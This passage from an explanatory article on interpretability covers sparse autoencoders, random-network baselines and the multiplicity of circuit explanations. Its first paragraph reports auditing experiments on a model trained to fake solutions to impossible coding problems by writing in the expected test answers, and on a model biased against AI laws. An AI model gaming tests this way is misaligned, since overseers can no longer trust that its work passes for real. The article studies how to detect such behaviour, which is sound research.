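A tool could also provide the right evidence without helping the agent. One model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Like the component that matched the chip's clock, the features were relevant, but the agent still had to form a hypothesis from them. In another case, the agent followed up on features about regulation, which helped it discover that a model was biased against AI laws. It succeeded in 8 of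 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone and 15 of 16 using each of two of the tools based on varied prompts.

The results depend partly on the agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model that the company has since replaced. A better agent might learn more from the same evidence. However, training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave a clear trace in its activations, so these models may be easier to audit than one that develops an unwanted behaviour during ordinary training.

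### Networks that have learned nothing

An untrained network contains no learned concepts, so researchers can test a method on it without having to build in a known answer. If the method seems to find as much there as in a trained network, its results can't show what training produced.

Thomas Heap and colleagues applied this test to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. Then they trained autoencoders on the activations, had another language model describe a sample of the features, and checked how well each description predicted which words activated the feature. The scores for the random and trained versions overlapped in the largest model and differed more in the smaller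 ones.

When the researchers gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, the autoencoders' scores fell almost to chance, which shows that they had not been finding patterns in pure noise. A random network normally processes a given word in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "ice" in a network that has learned nothing about ice.

Heap and colleagues then used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread across different words. A feature that responds to only one word has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to eight words has 3 bits. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random models they mostly kept responding to one or a few. Training therefore changes the features in a way that the usual scores don't measure.

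Success on one artificial test may not transfer to another. Korznikov and colleagues point out that earlier tests of autoencoders on artificial data typically used only about twice as many features as dimensions. Their own test, in which most types of autoencoder did badly, used 32 times as many features as dimensions, which is closer to how researchers use autoencoders on language models.

TopK, the type that did best in that test, has a different weakness on real models. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that its features depend more on the random starting point than those of an older type.

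### Many explanations of one network

So far, a "known answer" has meant a single correct explanation. A small network that computes "exclusive or" shows why there may be several. It has three hidden units, and its output is max(0, unit 1 − 2 × unit 2 − unit 3):

| *a* | *b* | Unit 1: max(0, *a* + *b*) | Unit 2: max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) | Unit 3: max(0, 1 − *a* − *b*) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
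| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who counts any activation of unit 1 above zero as "yes" will say that unit 1 detects at least one 1, unit 2 detects two, and the output means "at least one, but not both". A researcher who counts only an activation of 2 as "yes" will say that unit 1 detects two 1s, unit 3 detects none, and the output means "neither two nor none". Both accounts fit every row. Removing unit 3 doesn't change the output, so units 1 and 2 form a smaller circuit that also works.

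In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted such alternatives in a trained network with two hidden layers of three units. They found 85 circuits that computed "exclusive or" perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 ways, for a total of about 45,500 interpretations. They also took two algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might run, testing each place by swapping activations between inputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

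As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network to compute several logic functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer units unused. The researchers still found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s.

These numbers probably make the problem look worse than it is. The researchers allowed only yes-or-no descriptions. In the example above, someone free to use numbers would say that unit 1 counts the 1s, which covers both accounts. Many of the circuits may also differ only in whether they include a part that has no effect, like unit 3.

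Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and they use whichever is convenient. Someone who wants to predict or control a network might choose between explanations in the same way. But explanations that agree on every tested input can disagree about an untested one, or about what happens when a part fails, so it's worth looking for a case where their predictions differ.

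*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) looks at the related case of several networks that do the same task. The researchers trained 30 small networks to read a string of 0s and 1s and keep track of whether the number of 1s so far was odd. All 30 were always right. The smallest set of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen, and four units in one.

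They did the same for GPT-2 small and five models with the same design, which differed from one another only in their random starting weights. The task was to continue a sentence with the right name, and all six models were at least 98.9% accurate. Exactly one pair of attention heads was enough in each of the five models, but GPT-2 small needed at least three heads. A narrow enough question can therefore have a single answer for one network, but the answer may be different for another network that does the task equally well.
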